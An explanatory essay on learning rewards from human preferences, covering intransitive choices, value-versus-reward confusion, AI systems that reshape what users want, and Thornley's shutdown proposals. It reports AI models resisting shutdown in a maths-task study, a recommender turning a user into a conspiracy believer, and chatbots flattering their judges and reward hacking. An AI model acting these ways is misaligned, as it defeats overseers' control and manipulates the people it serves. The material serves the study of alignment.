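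An agent can have a best policy even when no reward function expresses its goal. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) proves this for tasks of limited length. The proof assumes that preferences are complete and transitive and that they satisfy a weaker form of independence, in which mixing the same third outcome into two options can turn a preference into indifference but cannot reverse it. The agent can then work backwards from the last step, choosing the best available action after each history, because improving one branch of a plan never makes the whole plan worse.

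One example is a goal with a tie-breaker. Suppose a delivery robot should minimise the chance of injuring anyone and consider speed only when two routes are equally safe. Any list of routes has a best one under this goal. But a reward function would have to weigh injury against time. If it treats an injury as equivalent to a million minutes of delay, the robot will accept a one-in-a-billion chance of injury to save a minute, because that risk counts as only 0.001 minutes. Any finite penalty for injury leads to such a trade when the risk is small enough. The goal violates continuity, so a designer can do without that condition, but the proof still relies on completeness and transitivity.

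### One score for every answer

In practice, designers rarely test these conditions. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. For a language model, the outputs are two answers y and y′ to the same prompt. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

where r is the score that the reward model gives each answer to that prompt. This is the choice rule of the noisy value learner, with T set to 1. A computer adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, and the language model then trains with the score as its reward.

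The formula assumes a complete and transitive ranking, because it gives every answer a numerical score. It also means that the strength of some preferences determines the strength of others. If A beats B 70% of the time, their scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If B also beats C 70% of the time, the scores of A and C differ by about 1.69, so A must beat C 84% of the time. If people choose A over C only 70% of the time, their order of preference is still transitive, but no scores fit all three percentages exactly. With equal numbers of comparisons, the closest fit predicts 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes preferences like these, which a reward model can rank but Bradley–Terry can't match, from preferences with cycles.

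Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and people compare each pair equally often. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the data unchanged, so the best-fitting scores must stay the same too. The three scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

Counting wins also leads to equal scores. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must match its actual wins. Each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, which averages 50%, as equal scores predict. The same scores would fit someone who was indifferent between the three answers, or who couldn't rank them and picked at random, so the scores can't distinguish either of these people from someone with a strong cycle.

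*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the scores also depend on which pairs people compare. If nobody compares A with C, the fit gives A the highest score and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the actual rate is only 30%. A language model trained on these scores would learn to give A, although most people prefer C.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do. In Condorcet's paradox, three people each rank answers A, B and C consistently, but when their rankings are pooled, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The fitted scores are again equal.

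### What people judge when they compare behaviour

A reward model can also predict people's choices fairly well even if it is based on a wrong interpretation of those choices. When the AI system is a robot or plays a game, people often compare short clips of behaviour, called segments. The most common assumption is that they judge each segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it.

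*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where preferences don't seem to follow partial return, the sum of the rewards in a segment. The agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, but most viewers would presumably prefer the first.

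Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the segment + V*(end)]

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a state. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, V*(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave three to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away leave seven, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

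To compare the two assumptions, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van gained money for reaching its destination and lost money for hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction error, measured as log loss, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. The improvement is modest, since the regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return.

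The regret model assumes that people know the best policy, which they often don't. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) suggests that people instead judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards in the segment plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach some treasure on a grid. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right might prefer a segment in which it heads left. A learner given the real map would infer that the left edge is rewarding in itself if it assumed regret. If it assumed bootstrapped return, it could attribute the choice to a mistaken estimate and still recover the right reward.

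| Assumption | What the person judges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards within the segment | People also care where a segment leads |
| Regret | Shortfall from the best behaviour | People may be wrong about what is best |
| Bootstrapped return | Rewards within the segment plus an estimate of what follows | The learner must work out both rewards and estimates from the same choices |

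*SP3O* (2026) takes a position between partial return and regret, in which people extrapolate from what they see in the segment.

The way a question is presented also affects what people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught everyone the same rewards in the delivery game, then showed one group each segment's partial return and another group its regret. Each group's choices fitted the displayed quantity better than a control group's choices did, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate either quantity had a similar effect, but only the training in partial return carried over to a different game, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.

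A designer can use this to bring people's answers closer to what the algorithm assumes. But the participants judged by rewards someone else had assigned, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an interface would shift choices based on people's own preferences.

### Mistaking an advantage or a value for a reward

Suppose people judge regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm finds numbers that explain people's choices and treats them as rewards, but *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that they are really advantages. An action's advantage is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action, minus the total it could expect if it took the best one. In the goal example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2.

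An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still behaves well, because its highest possible total reward is 0, and it gets that only by choosing a best action every time. It also learns faster, because each advantage already accounts for the action's later consequences.

Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 1.5 to the reward for every step changes none of the predicted choices, but a step towards the goal is now worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5. The agent can then gain 1 every two steps by walking back and forth, so it never has a reason to finish.

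Knox and colleagues compared two agents on small grids. One treated the fitted numbers as rewards, and the other took the action with the highest number. The agents' performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from the sign of the best available loop's total and whether the best policy finished the task. The problem shrank when the training segments continued past the end of the task with rewards of 0, which brought the numbers closer to the right zero point.

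Language model training usually treats each answer as a separate task. The model should then give the highest-scoring answer, whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The distinction would matter if developers used the same scores to maximise a total over a long conversation.

Mistaking a value for a reward can do much more harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. If people compare single steps from the same state by their bootstrapped return, the standard method can recover people's estimates of future reward instead of the reward itself. An assistant trained this way would treat eating vegetables as something Alice wants for its own sake.

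We can illustrate the paper's main example with coffee. An agent gets a reward of 0 for waiting, −1 for grinding beans and 20 for drinking. It can keep grinding indefinitely, but after drinking it has to wait an average of 100 steps before it can grind again. The best policy is to grind once, drink and wait, which earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

| State | True reward | Value, with waiting set at 0 |
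|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Grinding | −1 | 18.6 |
| Drinking | 20 | 19.8 |

Grinding has almost as high a value as drinking because it is only one step away from drinking. If the agent receives these values as rewards, it can earn 18.6 per step by grinding forever, but only about 0.38 per step by drinking and waiting. So it grinds forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

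Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of value with reward can have this effect. In the coffee example, giving grinding a reward of 1 would be enough, even if the other rewards were correct. Using advantages as rewards would not cause the same failure, because continuing to grind has an advantage of about −1.2.

The failure depends on the goal being hard to repeat and the means easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues expect many real tasks to be like this, but their proof covers only the three-state example.

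### Training without a single score

Some methods work directly with the probability that people prefer one answer to another, without assuming that it comes from scores. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to give answers that people prefer to the other's. A policy is in equilibrium if no rival beats it more than half the time.

In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against a policy that always gives A, its win rate is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 50%, and it does equally well against B or C. A policy that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time. Versions used in practice usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies a formula with this penalty to diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

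*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, looks for the equilibrium. In each round, an answer's reward is its expected win rate against the policy's current answers. If the policy always gives A, the reward is 0.7 for C, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the policy shifts towards C. B then becomes the best reply, followed by A again. The policy may keep cycling, but in theory its average over all rounds approaches a third for each answer. The reward is relative to the alternatives, like many of the values that people and starlings learned, but the method recalculates it whenever the alternatives change.

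The equilibrium doesn't identify the best answer. If the cycle comes from three groups of people with different rankings, the equilibrium gives everyone their favourite answer one time in three. A system that could distinguish the groups would serve them better.

A general preference model can predict a cycle because it gives each answer several numbers instead of one. In a simple version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that y beats y′ are

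k × sin(angle from y to y′)

With A, B and C spaced 120 degrees apart and k at 0.98, each answer beats the next 70% of the time. But the circle can't represent a fourth answer that beats all three. Wherever we put it, the model predicts that at least one of the three beats it, so the model needs more dimensions.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The researchers tested the split model on artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75%, as the models learned the three pairs involving the best answer and guessed the other three. The split model reached this stage sooner than an ordinary general preference model and ended up more accurate. A two-dimensional general preference model failed to learn the cycle.

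The researchers created the cycle by judging each pair on a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. If the data had recorded which quality people were judging, a separate ranking for each quality would have been enough to represent the preferences. This fits Walasek and Brown's view that options can be compared only for a purpose.

Allowing ties relaxes a different assumption, that people can always pick a winner. Participants in the 2022 delivery experiment could answer "same" or "can't tell". The algorithm counts "same" as half a win for each segment, which pulls their scores closer together. Knox and colleagues left out the "can't tell" answers, although they note that someone might try to extract information from them. The fitted function still scores the segments in those pairs, so it ranks them.

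A reward model can also predict ties. One way is to require a lead of size τ (tau) for a win:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y′) − τ]))

With equal scores and τ at 1, each answer wins 27% of the time and 46% of comparisons are ties. But the model still treats a tie as a sign that the two answers are close on a single scale. If one answer improves slightly, the model predicts that it will win more often. Someone who couldn't rank the two answers before the improvement might still be unable to rank them after it. To represent her, a model would have to learn both which answers people prefer and which pairs they can't rank.

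### How common cycles are, and whether the new methods help

These methods matter most if human feedback is often intransitive, which is hard to establish. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes pooled human judgements and language models' judgements as routinely intransitive. Its evidence includes Tversky's experiment, but he chose gambles and participants likely to produce cycles, so we can learn little from his result about how often cycles occur when people compare chatbot answers.

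Cycles can be easy to miss in ordinary feedback data. Finding one requires at least three answers to the same prompt, and many datasets have only two. In other datasets, people score each answer, which rules out cycles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of scores and found many inconsistencies, including 136 cases out of 683 in the PRISM dataset. These inconsistencies are a good reason to doubt that every judgment reflects a stable preference, but they don't measure how often cycles occur.

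Language model judges are easier to test for transitivity because researchers can ask them about every pair of answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) did this with Llama 3 models and counted the violations, varying the order of the answers to reduce position bias. Such a count can show whether an AI judge gives reliable feedback, but the judge may violate transitivity where the people it stands in for would not.

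Another approach is to keep Bradley–Terry and clean the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrected comparisons that formed cycles or gave them less weight if they conflicted with a reward model trained on more carefully checked human judgements. Its combination of human and AI labelling agreed with human checks 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human labelling alone. This cleaning is sensible if most cycles are errors. But a reward model that gives each response a single score disagrees with at least one comparison in every cycle, so the method would also flag cycles that reflect real preferences.

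The evidence that game-theoretic training helps is mostly indirect. Tsai and colleagues rebuilt a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization and tested it on two small models with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to instructions. After three rounds, the win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

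Each result comes from a single run on models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o acted as both teacher and final judge. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output, and a test in which a program scored 86.5% on this benchmark by always giving the same specially crafted reply.

The gains, even if real, aren't evidence that dropping transitivity helped. The practical version rates each answer separately and trains on pairs whose ratings are far apart, which restores the single scale that the theory removed. Much of the gain probably came from the teacher's answers and from reusing earlier pairs, since removing either lowered scores by 6 to 10 points. SimPO, a method that assumes a single scale, took a similar small model to 44.7% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The figures aren't directly comparable because the judge and opponent were different,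 but large gains don't require giving up transitivity.

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game to several opponents and report better results than earlier game-theoretic methods, including when annotators' preferences vary. The earlier methods also avoid single scores, so this comparison doesn't show how much using a single score worsens results. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* adds that general preference models remain vulnerable to reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in the model of what people like. Training against a flawed model may therefore reach an equilibrium that people wouldn't endorse.

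In a better test, the same people would compare all three pairs of answers for many prompts. Researchers could then use those comparisons to train two systems from the same starting model, one with single scores and the other with a general preference model. New people would judge the two systems' answers, separately for prompts with and without cycles. If the general preference model helped only where there were cycles, that would be good evidence that it had captured preferences a single score can't represent. Researchers could also ask people to repeat the cyclic comparisons while judging one quality at a time. If most of the cycles disappeared, it would be simpler to fit a separate score for each quality, although someone would still have to decide how to weigh the scores.

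## What an AI system should be asked to want

Even a perfect reward model of people's choices wouldn't settle whether an AI system should serve those choices. Many researchers don't address this question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

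The simplest target is revealed preference, which means whatever a person chooses. An AI with this target copies the distortions in people's learned values. In Bavard's experiment, it would keep picking the likely 10 cents over the unlikely euro. If someone who can't rank law against music happens to pick law, the AI will treat law as her preference and steer her towards it.

An obvious improvement is to serve what people would choose if they knew more and thought for longer. This works well for simple mistakes. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben picks up a can of anchovies, perhaps because he thinks it contains tuna. An assistant that knows he hates anchovies should get him tuna.

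Other corrections are harder to justify. The forum post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes someone who enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, then is disgusted to learn they are ant larvae. On reflection, he attributes the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects and partly discounts it. Another diner might reflect just as carefully and decide to trust her disgust. More facts about escamoles wouldn't show which of them had made a mistake.

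*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also points out that correcting preferences for ignorance doesn't always tell an AI which ones to serve. Some people change what they value by an act of will or by adapting to their circumstances, and their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

### One set of choices, many explanations

To correct a person's mistakes, an AI first has to distinguish them from her preferences, but it observes only her choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains behaviour using a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices and includes any biases and errors.

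Suppose it watches someone who has learned the symbols in Bavard's experiment. She takes a 75% chance of €1 over a 25% chance of €1, and a 75% chance of 10 cents over a 25% chance of 10 cents. She also takes the 75% chance of 10 cents over the 25% chance of €1. Each row below explains all three choices:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her in the last choice |
|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible | Correctly within the original pairs, but by old rank across pairs | The unlikely euro |
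| To win as often as possible, whatever the amount | Without error | The likely 10 cents |
| As little money as possible | As in the first row, but always taking the option she means to avoid | The likely 10 cents |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that happens to produce these choices | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching a person for longer doesn't narrow down the reward function, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

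Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit, fails here if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to generate her behaviour, and the one in which she wants nothing does little more than that, so it is close to the shortest possible. The explanation in which she wants to lose money is only slightly longer than the one in which she wants to gain it, because it adds two minus signs, one to her wants and one to her planner.

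A sensible explanation is probably longer than the one in which she wants nothing, since it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it might have to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and program lengths depend on the programming language. But reversing a reward function and its planner is easy in any ordinary language, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

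The AI therefore needs an assumption about which choices to trust. When Anlló and colleagues wrote out the prizes and their probabilities, most people took the option with the higher average payoff. We can reasonably conclude that they had wanted the money all along, but only if we assume that people choose better when they are shown the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them.

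*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An AI would then give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer, and would rule out the explanation that the woman is trying to lose money and always failing. Armstrong and Mindermann expected this approach to be extremely difficult in practice, but it seems more promising than choosing the simplest explanation of people's behavior.

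Looking inside the chooser can also help. In another of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could tell from her code whether she had used the cards or Bob's behaviour. To read a person's brain in the same way, we would have to know what its signals represent, which neuroscientists still dispute even for a monkey choosing between juices.

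### Serving rewards, or the reasons for a choice

An AI could ignore people's choices and aim at the innate reward functions that people learn from. Butlin asks whether a life that scored highly on these functions would be good for the person. Such a life would probably include plenty of food, close relationships and little physical suffering. If progress in learning is also rewarding, as some researchers think, such a life would also include knowledge and new skills.

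Innate rewards should be more stable than learned values because they don't depend on what a person happened to learn first. But they may vary with context. If Molinaro and Collins are right, people find it rewarding to pick the best option available, so the reward for a choice depends on the alternatives.

A more serious worry is that an AI could produce the reward without the good life. The computer scientist Andrew Barto points out that in standard theory the reward reaches the agent from outside, whereas animals generate reward signals inside their own brains. If so, an AI could give someone a highly rewarding life by stimulating her brain. If pleasure is the reward, it could also use the philosopher Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, which simulates a wonderful life. The worry remains even if one replies that only real friendship is rewarding, not the signal it produces, because a brain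 has to recognise friendship from what it perceives. A good enough simulation would therefore produce the same signal, perhaps with fewer resources.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI should learn why people value things. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things she values. Suppose flu has a value of −10 for her, staying well has a value of 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. If being vaccinated has no intrinsic value, its total value is

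V(vaccinated) = (0.08 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.2

If the vaccine turns out not to work against this year's strain, an AI that knows her reason for wanting it can work out that the vaccine's value has fallen to 0. An AI that had stored only the value 1.2 would keep sending her for injections, much as the habitual rat keeps pressing for pellets it won't eat. It would also be treating a means as something she wants for itself, which is the mistake Marklund and colleagues describe.

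An AI that knows people's reasons can also predict preferences that nobody has ever shown. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because it would threaten their health. The same reasoning applies to new technologies and unprecedented disasters, where there are no past choices to learn from.

The AI still has to start by inferring a person's basic values from behaviour that fits several explanations. Miriam, for example, might get vaccinated only because her employer requires it. The formula also gives every outcome a single number, so it would rank law against music even if Miriam had no ranking. De Font-Reaulx defends the single scale with evidence that the brain compares options on a common scale, but that evidence is mixed. He also leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if she would quit once she learned the risks.

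### When the AI can change the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change what a person wants. Its model replaces the usual single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ (theta) is the person's current state of mind. This can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world.

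In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a believer by the next step. If it does nothing, he stays in his ordinary state or returns to it. He scores the AI's actions differently in the two states:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Believing Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose each step is a day, Bob starts in his ordinary state, and the AI plans for four days. The best policy depends on whose scores count:

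| Scores that count | Show every day | Never show | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start, for all four days | −400 | 40 | Never show |
| Bob's on each day, as he is that day | −100 + 300 = 200 | 40 | Show every day |
| Bob's at the end, for all four days | 400 | 40 | Show every day |

Under the middle row's scores, the AI gains by making Bob easier to please. Over two days, leaving him alone scores higher, by 20 to 0, but from the third day onwards changing him comes out ahead. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this case. They compare the bottom row to training on people's judgements of finished answers, where a chatbot can gain by flattering or misleading the person judging it.

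The middle row adds scores from two versions of Bob, but his preferences don't determine how to convert one version's scores into the other's. Dividing all of believing Bob's scores by ten would leave his preferences the same. Over n days, showing him conspiracy theories would then score 10n − 110, compared with 10n for doing nothing, so the AI would never score higher by changing him. Whether the AI decides to change Bob therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

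Using only a person's starting preferences can preserve the wrong ones, even though it looks safer. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer, converting him back if he begins to doubt. Starting preferences can also give an AI a reason to change someone. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An AI that serves his ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

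Planning only one step ahead would protect ordinary Bob. But it can also encourage harmful influence, such as clickbait that gets an immediate click but later loses the reader's trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Under this rule, the AI does nothing in Bob's case. Each rule either permits bad influence in some example or is so cautious that the AI is often useless.

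The scores alone can't determine the right answer. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores as Bob's to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but any rule based only on the scores must treat them alike.

One objection is that Bob and Diana differ in ways the model leaves out. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's scores once he believes them rest on false beliefs, and correcting those beliefs might restore his old preferences. Diana needn't be wrong about anything in either state. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve the poet's case, because he may know exactly how unhappy he will be.

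### Norms for the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone it affects should have a say in those norms. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. If someone is choosing between law and music, a good assistant helps them make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It leaves people free to change their minds through experience and reflection, doesn't manipulate them, and may refuse to help them harm others.

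Roles supply some of the information that the scores leave out. Encouraging a reluctant client like Diana is part of a personal trainer's job, but turning people into conspiracy theorists isn't part of recommending videos. Context-dependent preferences also cause less trouble if each AI uses them only in the context where people expressed them.

According to the paper, companies already train chatbots partly in this way, even though they describe the process as learning preferences. The people who compare answers usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless each one is, rather than which would make their own lives better.

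People still have to agree on the norms and interpret them. "Don't manipulate" is little use until they decide when encouragement becomes manipulation. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that consulting communities burdens them with explaining their values. Communities without the institutions to do this may end up with worse AI systems, which could deepen existing inequalities. Role norms also leave hard cases unresolved. A good assistant would warn the poet that he'll be unhappy, but if he insists, the norm of respecting his values conflicts with the norm of caring about his welfare.

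### Leaving gaps in the AI's own preferences

People's preferences may be incomplete whether or not anyone wants them to be. Thornley, who showed how an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps, proposes deliberately giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

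An agent that ranks everything will find it difficult to leave its shutdown button alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about interfering with the button only because of what follows. Such an agent will reliably stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects without a shutdown, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after one. If its preferences are complete, the only other possibility is exact indifference, which the slightest improvement to either outcome would end.

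Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. Such a delivery robot would prefer 10 parcels by noon to 9 by noon, and 40 by evening to 39 by evening. It would have no preference between 10 by noon and 40 by evening, and raising the 40 to 41 wouldn't change that.

Suppose someone may switch off a delivery robot at noon, and blocking the off button would cost the robot one delivery. If it blocks the button, it will have delivered 9 parcels if it stops at noon, or 39 if it stops in the evening. If it leaves the button alone, it will have delivered 10 or 40. Leaving the button alone is better for either stopping time, but the robot might still block it because blocking makes the later stopping time more likely. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley argues that under some further conditions, an agent will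 ignore how likely each stopping time is. A robot that did this would have no reason to block the button.

Ordinary training would work against this, because a robot that runs until evening delivers more parcels and gets more reward. Thornley and his colleagues use a reward called DReST, which shrinks the more often the agent has already chosen the same stopping time. To get the most reward, the agent has to vary when it stops and do as well as it can each time.

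In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley and his colleagues tried this reward in gridworlds, small simulated environments where an agent moves from square to square. Their results suggest that training can produce the intended behaviour in simple cases, but we don't yet know whether it would work in agents that spend days writing software. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any trajectory (a record of an agent's actions) into a shutdown test, which might help us find out.

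Thorstad's main objection is that such solutions make agents perform worse. A robot that has no preference about when it stops may also have too little reason to guard against a flat battery or a thief. Designers could make recharging part of its task, but they would need to foresee every case like this.

He also doubts that the danger justifies the drawbacks. The best evidence of danger he discusses comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When a prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to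 comply.

These results suggest that clear instructions can do much to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown. But we can learn little from a harmless maths exercise about an agent with a strong reason to keep running, and Thornley wants a safeguard that still works when instructions fail.

Thorstad suggests an alternative, using his dog as an example. The dog would rather eat something revolting but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. This would probably reduce performance less. The agent would still need a reason not to avoid hearing the request, because even a dog that means to obey might learn to stay out of earshot.

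*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* extends Thornley's idea from shutdown to influence over users. An assistant that earns more reward from easy requests has a reason to persuade people to make them. It would lose that reason if it had no preference between serving one series of requests and serving another. Suppose an AI ranked the ways of serving ordinary Bob against each other, and the ways of serving believing Bob against each other, but had no preference between any option in one group and any in the other. It would gain nothing by converting Bob, but it would also have no reason to avoid converting him by accident. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build such gaps in preference into large systems.

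### The case for staying with preferences

Defenders of preference-based alignment can accept many of these criticisms, because most of them apply to a crude version of the view. People can have preferences about more than single choices. Bob can have a preference about how his mind changes, and he may strongly object to a recommender making him a believer. An AI that respected this objection would still be serving his preferences.

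Designers can also allow for gaps in preferences by giving each outcome several scores or a range of scores. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself recommends such representations, and accepts that a single reward is adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries. Changing preferences don't rule out a reward function either. Deciding whose scores count is the difficult part, but Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can always express that decision as an ordinary reward, provided the AI's state includes everything that has happened so far.

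A defender of the preference-based view may also argue that people arrive at norms by comparing what they want from one another, so role norms are a kind of preference too. Critics usually answer that a comparison is only evidence about a norm, and that if most raters call a flattering answer honest, they are wrong. The two sides may train an AI on the same data, but they disagree about what to do when the raters are mistaken.

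The most persuasive reason to stay close to people's stated preferences is that doing so limits the AI's authority. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI devoted to someone's true reward function would take control away from her whenever she chose badly. That would be alarming even if the AI were right about what she wanted, and because of the identification problem, it would have little reason to be confident that it was. Letting her refuse, even when she is mistaken, protects her from the AI's errors about her.

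But a right to refuse protects Bob only until the AI has changed what he would refuse. Designers could ask him before the first conspiracy video how he wants the recommender to influence him, and ask again after he has spent some weeks without it. If his answers agreed, they would be much better evidence of what he wants than his clicks. If they disagreed, the designers would need a norm beyond his preferences to decide which answer to follow.
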